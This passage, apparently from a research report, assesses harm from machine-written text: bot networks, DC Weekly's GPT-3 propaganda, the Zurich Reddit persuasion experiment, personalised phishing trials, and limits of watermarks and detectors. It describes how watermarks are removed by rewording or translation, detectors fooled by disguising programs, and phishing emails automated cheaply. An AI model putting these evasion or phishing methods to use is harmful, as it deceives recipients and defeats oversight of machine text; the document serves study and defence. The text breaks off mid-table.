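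Behaviour can also expose operators who remember to delete error messages. The Insider, an investigative news site, describes a pro-Trump network of more than 1,360 accounts on X. A quarter of its posts appeared at a rate of more than 200 words a minute, faster than any human user could manage. The security company Alethea reports that pro-Trump bots began contradicting and arguing with one another over the Epstein files in 2025 because they drew on different partisan sources. A classifier that examined each post separately would have missed the contradiction.

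### What a random audit could settle

Finding misuse that nobody already suspects requires picking texts at random and investigating them thoroughly. Existing audits do only part of this. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 200 flagged newspaper articles and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI. Readers would have learned of the rest only through a detector. But this is evidence of undisclosed use, which isn't always misuse, and the researchers say they draw no conclusions about anyone's intent.

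In a comparison on 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with Pangram on 98% of those Pangram had classed as human-written and 78% of those it had classed as machine-written. This comparison is useful, but two classifiers can make the same mistake, so an audit also needs another kind of evidence, such as drafts, interviews with the named authors or the model provider's logs.

Suppose an agency draws 1,000 public comments at random. One team runs a detector on them. A second team, without seeing the detector's results, looks for leftover chatbot messages, suspicious timing and false claims. Investigators then contact the sender of every comment that either team flagged, to establish which comments were machine-written and meant to deceive.

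If the detector finds 30 deceptive comments and the other clues reveal 20, with 12 on both lists, the detector has found 18 that the other clues did not reveal. That would be a good argument for having one. If it had added only one or two, the agency could reasonably do without it.

The overlap also allows an estimate of how many comments both teams missed. If the two searches are independent, the total is about

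*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each search found and *m* is the number on both lists. Here that gives 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The teams found 38 between them, so about 12 remain unseen. The real number is probably higher, because a careless sender is easier to catch by either method and a careful one may escape both. The investigators should therefore also contact a random selection of the senders whom neither team picked out.

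Journals, conferences and public agencies could do this now, since they have the submissions and can usually contact the senders. It would be harder on X. Yang and Menczer warned in 2023 that the platform's decision to end free data access for researchers might make it impossible to repeat their study or find new bots.

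## Whether machine-written text made the harm greater

To judge how much harm a language model added, researchers have to compare the harm done with what the same people could have done without the model. Campaigners faked millions of comments on net neutrality with search-and-replace, and romance scammers cheated people long before ChatGPT. So even an audit that found every deceptive comment in a consultation wouldn't show that language models had increased the harm.

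A model might add harm by letting someone send more text, making each text more persuasive, or fitting each text better to its reader. For example, a fraudster who sends 10,000 copies of a clumsy email instead of 1,000 gains only from volume, while mentioning each recipient's job in the original 1,000 emails would improve their fit.

### DC Weekly before and after GPT-3

The best evidence from a real influence operation comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian operation. Most of its invented stories alleged Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated its false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

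For most of 2023, the site filled its pages with articles copied largely from The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using a language model to rewrite them instead. The wording suddenly stopped matching anything online, and one article that day included a notice that "OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" had generated it. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from before and after the switch in *Generative propaganda* (2025).

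After adopting the model, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months earlier in the year. Those months are the baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch. Wack and colleagues can't rule out other changes inside the operation, such as new staff. Copying an article takes seconds, so the effort of writing can't have limited the site's output before. The model may have saved time in other ways, since leaked notes show the operators also had it score articles for importance.

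The model also let the operators use new sources. It could translate Russian state media and give a Fox News report a more cynical tone. The rewritten articles were harder to trace, because searching for a sentence no longer led to the original.

Wack and colleagues also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They had a program estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

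*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of topic *i*. With natural logarithms, an article about one topic scores 0 and one split equally between two scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures how much each article mixes topics, not how many the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would average 0. The new sources are better evidence of a wider range. Articles about guns and crime also became more common, even after allowing for coverage of Ukraine and Israel, though that could be a side effect of copying different outlets.

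Wack and colleagues tested persuasion by drawing ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveying 880 American adults. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with their main claim. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. These results match the conclusion of an earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, whose measure of agreement Wack and colleagues adapted.

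The model therefore helped DC Weekly publish 2.4 times as many articles without making each one more persuasive. That is still useful to a propagandist, because the comparison was with articles written by people at established outlets. But the extra articles mainly made the site look like a real newspaper, while the operation's carefully prepared false stories did the direct damage. Nobody has shown that the number of people deceived rose in proportion to the number of articles.

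### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview found a much larger effect. Users of this Reddit forum award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, which gives researchers a ready measure of persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used language models to reply to 1,061 posts. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method:

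1. A model selected posts that it could answer without knowing about recent events.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. The generic kind used only the post. The personalised kind also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained further on comments that had won deltas.
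3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B shared the work for the first two kinds.
4. Another model compared the candidates in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the winner, and the account posted it after a delay, typically of about 15 minutes.

The personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for comments by human users. Personalisation made little or no difference, perhaps because a generic reply already answered the poster's own argument.

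Comparison with the 3% figure makes the models look better than they were, because that figure counts every direct reply to a post, including hasty ones, while each machine reply had been chosen over 15 others. A comparison with the forum's best debaters is fairer. The generic replies still had a higher success rate than about 96% of users who had already won at least 30 deltas.

The researchers analysed only 478 of the posts, because users had deleted the rest. A delta also doesn't show that someone's mind stayed changed. The biggest problem is that some accounts used false identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A person who invented the same experiences might also have become more persuasive, so the experiment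 can't separate the model's skill from the effect of the lies.

According to the team, no user suggested that AI might have written the comments. The forum learned of the experiment in April 2025, when its moderators published what the researchers had told them. The moderators objected that nobody had consented, and Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that they rejected the study's novelty as an excuse. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

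The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They had said their checks would keep harmful or unethical comments off the forum, which is hard to reconcile with posing as a rape victim. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, and the university promised an investigation and a stricter review process. The Decoder reports that the accounts made 1,783 comments and have all been suspended, and that the team decided not to publish its results. The study's figures therefore come from a short, anonymous preliminary summary.

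### Trials of phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Researchers can measure their effect by sending harmless versions and counting the clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, with 101 volunteers who had signed up to receive what they thought were marketing emails. The researchers' tool, which mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for each person and tailored an email to them.

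The click rate for these emails was 54%, the same as for emails by human experts. It was 56% when a person helped the model and 12% for ordinary scam emails. The volunteers were split into four groups of probably about 25 people each, so a rate of 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The trial shows that personalised emails got more clicks than ordinary ones, but it is too small to show that models match experts.

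*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, with about 7,700 people at a German university. Small open-weight models, including versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Phi, read the first five web pages found for each address, wrote a profile and composed an email. GPT-4o wrote the generic machine-written email.

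| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by open-weight models | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 3.7% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the second row because they divided those clicks by the number of emails sent.)

In the German trial, the two generic emails did about equally well, so machine writing alone did not help. Fitting the email to the recipient did. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier trial in a large organisation, also found similar results for human and machine emails.

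Personalisation probably raised the click rate by less than the near-tripling that Czybik and colleagues report. The models could personalise emails only for people with information online, but most people who got a generic email seem to have had no such information. Among recipients with similar amounts of public information, the click rates were 6–13% for the models' personalised emails, 6–8% for GPT-4o's generic email and 3–6% for the generic email written by a person. On these figures, personalisation raised the rate by about half compared with GPT-4o's generic email and roughly doubled it compared with the human-written one.

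More information about a target didn't make the emails more effective. People with the most public information had the lowest click rate, 6.3%, compared with 12.7% for people with the least. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles, which made the emails vaguer, while emails based on short profiles stuck to a few known facts.

The researcher's emails were more than twice as effective as the models', but each took seven minutes to write. Someone working at that rate could write about 340 emails in a 40-hour week and expect 80 clicks. The models took 45 seconds per email, so one rented graphics processor could produce 3,200 in the same time and get about 330 clicks, for around $80. A fraudster who doesn't care which employee clicks would therefore do better with the models.

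Newer models might do better still. Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their open-weight models in a small test. The university had also warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which may have made them more careful. But it had set its spam filter to let the emails through, and a click doesn't always lead to a stolen password.

### The machine-written share of malicious email

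Measuring what criminals actually do requires real malicious email, because trials show only what they could do. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda ran detectors on hundreds of thousands of messages that Barracuda had caught. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) explains that they measured the false positive rate on emails from before ChatGPT's release.

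By April 2025, an estimated 51% or more of spam was machine-written, compared with only about 14% of business email compromise messages. In these, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain a payment. The gap is probably because a spammer has thousands of messages to write, while someone impersonating a finance director may need only one short email.

These percentages don't show that people received more spam. If spammers switched from templates to a model and sent the same number of emails, the machine-written share would rise while the total stayed the same. The figures also leave out emails that got past Barracuda's filters.

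The study's lead author, quoted by Columbia Engineering, says that attackers mainly use AI to fix typos and grammar, not to change their strategies. They also use it to generate several versions of the same message. Cleaner emails may fool more people, but nobody has measured how much more money they bring in. Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, told TechRepublic that he worried more about cheap voice cloning, which he expects to make impersonation much more effective.

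### How far influence operations spread

For influence operations, OpenAI grades reach on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, wanted a measure that outside investigators could use without knowing an operation's aims. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
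3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

OpenAI rated none of the five operations it announced in May 2024 above Category 2. In February 2026, it rated the Rudnev campaign in Argentina and the campaign behind the fictitious Manuel Godsin at the low end of Category 4, because news sites had published some of their articles. It rated the Rybar network at the top of Category 3.

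A higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, while typical Facebook posts in the Rudnev campaign got fewer than ten reactions. The higher grades in 2026 also don't show that models had improved propaganda, since an editor could have accepted the same article from a human writer.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale also works poorly for operations whose operators don't want publicity. The people who had Claude imitate an Iranian activist in private conversations might have done serious harm without their operation leaving Category 1.

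### Whether demand limits misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people were worrying too much about machine-written misinformation. They considered three possible effects, starting with an increase in volume. They argued that false stories are already plentiful and free, yet most people read very few. A small, active and often strongly partisan minority reads most of them. That minority can already find as many as it wants, and a larger supply wouldn't give anyone more time to read.

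On persuasion, they replied that most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and so would never see the improved misinformation. Models can improve honest journalism too. Because reliable news is so much more common, they calculated that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news for misinformation to gain more overall. On tailoring messages to their readers, they argued that a model doesn't make it cheaper to reach people, and that targeted political messages usually have small effects.

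OpenAI traced six tweets to a single ChatGPT prompt and found that they got between 57 and more than 150,000 views. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed came from one with 827. The same model had written both, so the difference almost certainly came from the accounts. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects people had predicted.

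The Zurich experiment is the best evidence against them. Its accounts didn't need to build an audience, because each poster had asked strangers to argue and was likely to read the replies. Those people were unusually open to persuasion, so the delta rates are weak evidence about someone scrolling past a political post. But they suggest that a model can have a large effect once it has a reader's attention.

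The supply of text may also matter in ways that the argument from demand doesn't cover. DC Weekly's operators needed people to see that the site had plenty of articles, but didn't need anyone to read most of them. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that models make repetition more effective, since people tend to believe claims they have seen repeatedly and a model can reword a claim to make the repetition less obvious. Cheaper writing may also bring in more propagandists. An investigator at the security company Alethea told Axios that generative AI had lowered costs enough for many more firms to sell influence campaigns (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

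Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) found that machine-written text had become more common in collections of real disinformation since ChatGPT's release. This shows that propagandists and others use language models, but not that more people believe the resulting text.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledged that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media. They also set aside as speculative the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then feed them misinformation. The app studio has since used Claude to befriend people for money by posing as thousands of daters. No documented case yet shows anyone using such relationships to change political opinions on that scale.

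### The evidence for each kind of harm

| Kind of harm | More text? | More effect from each text? |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Yes, at DC Weekly | Not at DC Weekly; probably in direct argument, as in Zurich's experiment |
| Fraud | Cheap to produce, but no count shows that total volume rose | Yes in trials, when models personalised mass email |
| Flooding | Yes | No evidence, and the harm doesn't depend on it |
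| Passing off | Probably, but nobody has compared it with earlier cheating | No good evidence |
| Abuse | Briefly, on 4chan | No good evidence |

Flooding is the clearest case of added harm. Clarkesworld received so many machine-written stories that it had to close submissions for a while, and each one took up its editor's time even if it fooled nobody. The harm added by passing off machine-written text as one's own is harder to judge, because some students would otherwise have paid someone for an essay and some reviewers would have written two careless lines. Detectors can count machine-written reviews but can't show how many careless ones they replaced.

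When the problem is volume, an estimate of how many submissions are machine-written could show a magazine whether the number is increasing and whether a new rule has reduced it. But by the time researchers estimate that a model wrote 10% of a forum's replies, people have already read them and may have been persuaded. To warn people arguing with the Zurich accounts before they read a reply, the forum would have had to check each comment as it arrived.

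Even a timely warning that a machine had written an article would have been of limited use to DC Weekly's readers, because the human-written articles the site copied were just as persuasive.

For email, it makes more sense to look for signs of fraud than signs of machine writing, because an employee deciding whether to click needs to know if the sender is lying. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether 381 emails were suspicious, regardless of who or what had written them. It classified 97% correctly and wrongly flagged no legitimate ones. In the German trial, by contrast, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it. The two tests used different emails, so they don't prove that Claude would have caught the rest.

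## How often detectors miss machine text and how often they accuse wrongly

In October 2026, OpenAI published test results for textGrain, its watermark for ChatGPT. According to Rijo, the company set a false positive target of 1%. On psychology text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where a model has less choice of words.

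Many of the documented cases involved shorter texts, in which watermarks are harder to detect. A watermark's signal grows in proportion to the length of a text, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. Based on OpenAI's figures, the same detector would catch roughly 40% of 100-token passages, which are about as long as the longest comments that Weiss sent about Medicaid in Idaho, and about one in six 40-token tweets. These rough estimates assume that the text is as suitable for watermarking as text about psychology.

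### Edited passages and rival tests

OpenAI also measured how well the mark survives editing. The detector caught 92% of 400-token passages before any editing, 66% after the testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced a quarter (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

A quarter of a 300-word passage is 75 words, far more than most people change when they tidy up a chatbot's letter. Li Xiang, textGrain's lead author, told 樊 that the watermark mainly works against people who copy and paste a model's text unchanged. Some people in the documented cases were that careless, including the operators of fox8 and CopyCop, who left in the chatbot's own remarks.

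Nemecek and colleagues also aimed for 1% false positives, but found much lower detection rates for the public version of SynthID-Text, the method that Google and Anthropic have adopted. They caught only 39% of unedited 200-token passages and 56–59% of 400-token ones.

Much of the gap probably comes from how the two teams ran their tests. OpenAI developed textGrain for its own models, and its headline figures are for a subject that leaves many word choices open, which makes a watermark easier to detect. Nemecek and colleagues put open-ended questions to two small open-weight models. If those models put more of their probability on a single next word, the secret key had less effect on which word was chosen. They also used the SynthID-Text setting that leaves each reply's probabilities unchanged, which gives a weaker signal than the alternative. They scored each passage by a simple average,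 although the published software includes a trained detector that might do better.

Longer passages make detection much easier. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also scored SynthID-Text by a simple average, but they used passages of 1,000 tokens and caught 98%. The newest figures come from *Keyrings and TextOrca*, in which the French AI company Mistral describes its Keyrings watermark and a detector for it.

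| Watermark and tester | Passage | False positive target | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| textGrain, OpenAI | 200 tokens | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, OpenAI | 400 tokens | 1% | about 95% |
| textGrain, OpenAI | 400 tokens, a quarter of the words replaced | 1% | 17% |
| SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
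| SynthID-Text, Dao and colleagues | 1,000 tokens | 1% | 98% |
| Keyrings, Mistral | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% |

Mistral's result is impressive because it set a false positive target ten times stricter than the others did. But OpenAI and Mistral each ran their own comparisons. OpenAI says its textGrain matched or beat SynthID-Text, and Mistral says its Keyrings beats both.

None of this helps much with computer code. Nemecek and colleagues' detector scored a random marked text above a random unmarked one about 80% of the time for full-length prose, but only 55–57% for code, barely better than guessing. The programs were also short, with fewer than one in 100 from one model reaching 200 tokens.

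### Rewriting, translation and unmarked models

Someone who wants to remove a watermark usually can. Nemecek and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, find that rewording a text with another model greatly weakens the mark and that translating the text removes it. The mark survives when someone mixes marked passages into their own writing, as long as enough of the marked words remain.

People can also remove a mark by accident. If someone uses another company's program to translate a letter that Claude wrote, the translation loses Claude's mark even though it is still entirely machine-written.

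People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out the watermark. Researchers have tried to prevent this by putting the mark in the model's weights instead of in the program that draws each word. One method, GaussMark, adds a little random noise to some of the weights, and the noise serves as the key. Dao and colleagues detected it in 99% of 1,000-token passages. However, the developer has to add the noise before releasing the model, and people can keep using the many unmarked models they have already downloaded.

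### What the theorems say

In 2023, Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues at the University of Maryland proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on how much human and machine writing differ, which they measured by a quantity called total variation distance, *V*. If people and a model produce every possible text equally often, *V* is 0. If they never produce the same text, *V* is 1. The probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human one is then at most

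1/2 + *V* − *V*²/2.

If *V* is 0.2, even the best possible detector can reach only 0.68. If *V* is 0.9, the limit is 0.995, which barely constrains a detector.

The theorem implies that detection is doomed only if *V* shrinks towards 0 as models improve. Models have improved greatly since 2023, and the best classifiers still catch most of their plain output. *V* also depends on how much text the detector has. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues replied in the same year that unless a model matches human writing exactly, a detector can succeed if it gets enough text from the same source. This fits the results for the fox8 accounts, which detectors recognised much better from all their tweets than from single ones.

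A watermark deliberately increases *V*, so the limit matters less for marked text. *Watermarks in the Sand*, a 2023 paper by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, proves that an attacker can remove any watermark that preserves the quality of the text, under two main assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a version is still good, and must have a way to produce rewrites that often are. A student who can't tell a good essay on *Macbeth* from a bad one doesn't meet the first assumption without help. The proof also doesn't show how many people will try to remove a watermark.

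Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how much editing particular watermarks can survive. If a share *s* of a text's *n* tokens still carries the mark, the signal is proportional to *sn* and the chance variation to √*n*. Detection therefore fails once *s* falls well below 1/√*n*, which is 5% for a text of 400 tokens and 1% for one of 10,000.

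Predictable text makes this worse, and it hurts textGrain more than some other designs. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee write the surviving share as *n*^(−*p*) and the chance that the next token is anything but the likeliest one as *n*^(−*q*). As texts get longer, detecting textGrain requires

*p* + *q* < 1/2,

while the design that Aaronson developed at OpenAI requires only

2*p* + *q* < 1.

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens, a tenth of the marks survive, and at each step the model had only a 2.5% chance of choosing a word other than the most likely one. Then *p* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.4. The first sum is 0.65, which is too high, and the second is 0.9, which is low enough. The boundaries ignore constants and are exact only for infinitely long texts, so this example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

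textGrain gives up some detectability because it keeps part of each choice random even when the key is fixed, so that repeated questions get varied answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee show that this isn't a necessary price. They construct a toy watermark that keeps as much randomness and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. The comparison also assumes that one of textGrain's internal settings stays fixed as texts get longer. If that setting grows too, some of the disadvantage goes away, though OpenAI's present detector wouldn't benefit.

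### How classifiers have improved

In OpenAI's own test, the classifier it released in January 2023 labelled only 26% of machine-written texts as likely AI-written, and it gave the same label to 9% of human-written texts. At the newspaper in the earlier example, where a model wrote 500 of 10,000 letters, it would have flagged 130 machine-written letters and 855 human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023.

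In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, along with a RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output, the kind of detector that OpenAI released in 2019. They took 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, including news articles, novels, CVs and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write matching passages.

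| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged, by genre | Machine passages missed, by genre and model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

The old detector had become useless, while the three newer ones did well. Most of their errors were on short reviews.

These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best score threshold for each detector in each genre using the same passages on which they then measured its errors. Pangram's thresholds ranged from 0.002 out of 1 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels, whereas a teacher or editor normally uses one threshold for everything. But when Jabarian and Imas tried fixed thresholds, Pangram still made almost no errors on medium and long passages.

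*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) describes a smaller check with newer models, in which Pangram and GPTZero caught every machine text and wrongly flagged none of 200 human ones. But 200 texts are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. A detector with a rate of 1.5% would still flag none of 200 human texts about one time in 20.

The largest of these tests of human writing, reported in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), used 5,000 scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged one of them, a false positive rate of 0.02%, and the true rate is very unlikely to exceed 0.11%. But when language models rewrote abstracts, Pangram classed 45% of the results in the health sciences as fully human-written, along with 33% in the life sciences, 31% in the physical sciences and 27% in the social sciences. The miss rate depended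 strongly on which version of a model did the rewriting, so a detector that works this month may do worse when people switch to a new model.

So Pangram rarely flags human writing, but it misses many machine-written texts of this kind. That trade-off makes sense for a conference that might reject a paper over a flag, but it means a clean result doesn't prove that a person wrote the text.

### Texts that a person wrote and a model edited

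Most tests compare text written entirely by a person with text written entirely by a model, but much real writing combines the two. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on abstracts from 2013–15, before ChatGPT. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals. After a model had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023–25, the figures after light editing were 80% and 49%.

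When a detector flags human writing that a model has edited, whether the flag is an error depends on the rule. It is correct if a journal bans all use of language models, but if the journal bans only text whose words a model mostly chose, it is one of many false accusations. The false positive rates below 1% that some vendors advertise are for human writing that no model has edited.

Pangram also flagged 15% of the 2023–25 abstracts, and GPTZero 9%, before the researchers had edited any of them. Nobody knows how many of those authors had already used a model. Kobak and colleagues estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024 involved a model, which suggests that many of the flags were right.

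Pangram flagged most of the lightly edited abstracts in this test but missed about a third of the rewritten ones in the other, which seems odd. The two teams used different models and instructions and counted flags differently, so there is probably no single detection rate for "AI-assisted" writing.

Detectors' error rates vary even more when a program has disguised the machine text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* reports that both detectors missed more than 96% of rewritten abstracts that had been disguised this way. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram handled one commercial disguising program well, while its two rivals did not. A detector's maker can train it on known disguises, but new ones keep appearing.

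Some detectors offer a middle category, but counting it as machine text can lead to more false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) examines GPTZero and Pangram, which can label an essay "AI", "mixed" or "human". Both had very low false positive rates when the researchers counted only the "AI" label. When they also counted "mixed" essays and accepted GPTZero's less confident verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold.

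### False alarms from watermark detectors

Dao and colleagues tested the false positive rates advertised for watermarks and found that they were often wrong. Supporters of watermarks often cite a known false positive rate as an advantage over classifiers.

The usual calculation of a watermark's false positive rate averages over all the secret keys a provider might have picked, but the provider applies a single key to everyone's text. In the green-list scheme, one key might put "the" on the green list after "of", "in" and "on". These pairs are so common in English that people who have never used a language model will write more green words than expected. Another key might put "the" on the red list after the same words and flag hardly anyone. The average over both keys can be acceptable even though the first key wrongly flags people more often than that average.

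Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each watermark on 12 collections of text, with a target false positive rate of 1%. They called a key bad if its actual rate on a collection exceeded 1.5%. On the worst collection, 15% of green-list keys were bad, compared with 4.5% for textGrain. Some of the bad textGrain keys, though, wrongly flagged more than twice as many texts as intended. textGrain did better because it uses the four preceding tokens instead of one, so the same combination seldom recurs. However, editing damages a watermark more easily when it depends on more of the surrounding words.

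SynthID-Text had a more serious problem. Its main published detector has no formula for the false positive rate, so users set the threshold by running the detector on a sample of human text. Dao and colleagues set it using ordinary web pages. The threshold worked well on other web pages from the same source, but on Python code the detector wrongly flagged over a third of human-written programs, averaged across watermark keys. Almost no key produced too many false positives on about half of the 12 collections, but nearly every key did on the rest. The threshold also became less reliable as the gap in time widened between the web pages tested and those used to set it.

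Suppose a company checks 10,000 programs, 1,000 of them written by a model, and the detector catches all 1,000. With a false positive rate of one third, it would also flag 3,000 of the 9,000 programs that people wrote.

Google and Anthropic may have avoided this. Neither has published the details of its current detector, so Dao and colleagues had to assume that it resembles the published one. They also had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's technical report. Google's public software can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked", which is a useful safeguard.

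For watermarks that do have a formula, a straightforward repair is to demand much stronger evidence. If the false positive rate averaged over all keys is 0.0025%, then at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because more such keys would push the average above 0.0025%. The chance of drawing such a key is therefore at most 0.5%, and any other key flags an innocent text at most 0.5% of the time, so the total chance of a false accusation is at most the promised 1%.

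With this stricter threshold, Dao and colleagues found no bad keys for any watermark they could apply it to. On 1,000-token passages, the detection rate stayed at 99.9% for textGrain and fell from 98% to 93% for SynthID-Text scored by the simple average. The loss is greater on short passages, where detectors already miss the most machine text.

### Students who had to defend themselves

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told his class that he had pasted their final essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT answered yes for many of them, and he withheld grades. The university later said that nobody had failed or missed graduation because of this, that it had cleared several students, and that one had admitted using ChatGPT.

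The instructor used ChatGPT as a detector, which is a more basic mistake than trusting a weak one. ChatGPT could not look up what it had written for other people, and its answers will often agree with a user's suggestion that it wrote something. The students still had to prove that they had done their own work, just before they were due to graduate.

Other disputes have gone to court. Dao and colleagues cite a February 2025 lawsuit by a student on Yale's executive MBA programme, who denied using AI and challenged a year-long suspension. The lawsuit doesn't show that the accusation was false, but the suspension shows how serious the consequences of an accusation can be.

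*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) explains why such accusations are hard to answer. A detector gives only a score, whereas a plagiarism checker shows the copied source, which both teacher and student can read. A student can offer drafts, notes or a file's editing history, but someone who wrote the essay in one sitting may have none of these.

### Non-native and autistic writers

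False positives are harder to accept because they fall more heavily on non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers who had practised for the TOEFL, a language test for university applicants. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders (about 13 years old). *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also describes the study.

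The likely reason was the low perplexity of the TOEFL essays. People writing in a second language tend to use more common words and simpler sentences, which are easy for a language model to predict. To test this, the team had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the detectors flagged far more of them. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer, so the students could have avoided false accusations by using ChatGPT.

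This is good evidence about the detectors of early 2023, most of which serious users would not choose today. The essays were also short. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin later reported that its detector's results differed significantly between the two groups only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Turnitin sells the detector, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

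The finding that non-native writers are more predictable may not carry over to other languages either. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) repeats the comparison in Czech and finds that essays by non-native speakers were less predictable on average than essays by native speakers. Perhaps learners of Czech make more unexpected choices because the language has so many word endings.

Language skill is also hard to isolate as the cause. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that non-native and native writers may differ in subject, academic field and personal habits, any of which could affect a score. A fairer test compares the original and polished versions of the same text, since the author and content stay the same.

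Some people suspect that detectors also penalise autistic writers, whose style readers sometimes mistake for a machine's. The evidence is still mostly anecdotal. A university could test this by running its detector on essays from before 2022 and comparing the results for different groups of students.

Watermark detectors don't have this bias, because they look for a key rather than a plain style. But Nemecek and colleagues point out that a watermark may be easier to detect in some languages than in others.

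### What a flag is worth

As the newspaper example showed, even an unbiased detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The table below applies newer figures to 10,000 texts. The first three rows use textGrain's results for 200-token passages and for edited text, with the 1% target. The last row uses round figures close to Pangram's results on rewritten abstracts.

| Machine-written texts | Detection rate | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
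|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 80% | 1% | 800 | 90 | 90% |
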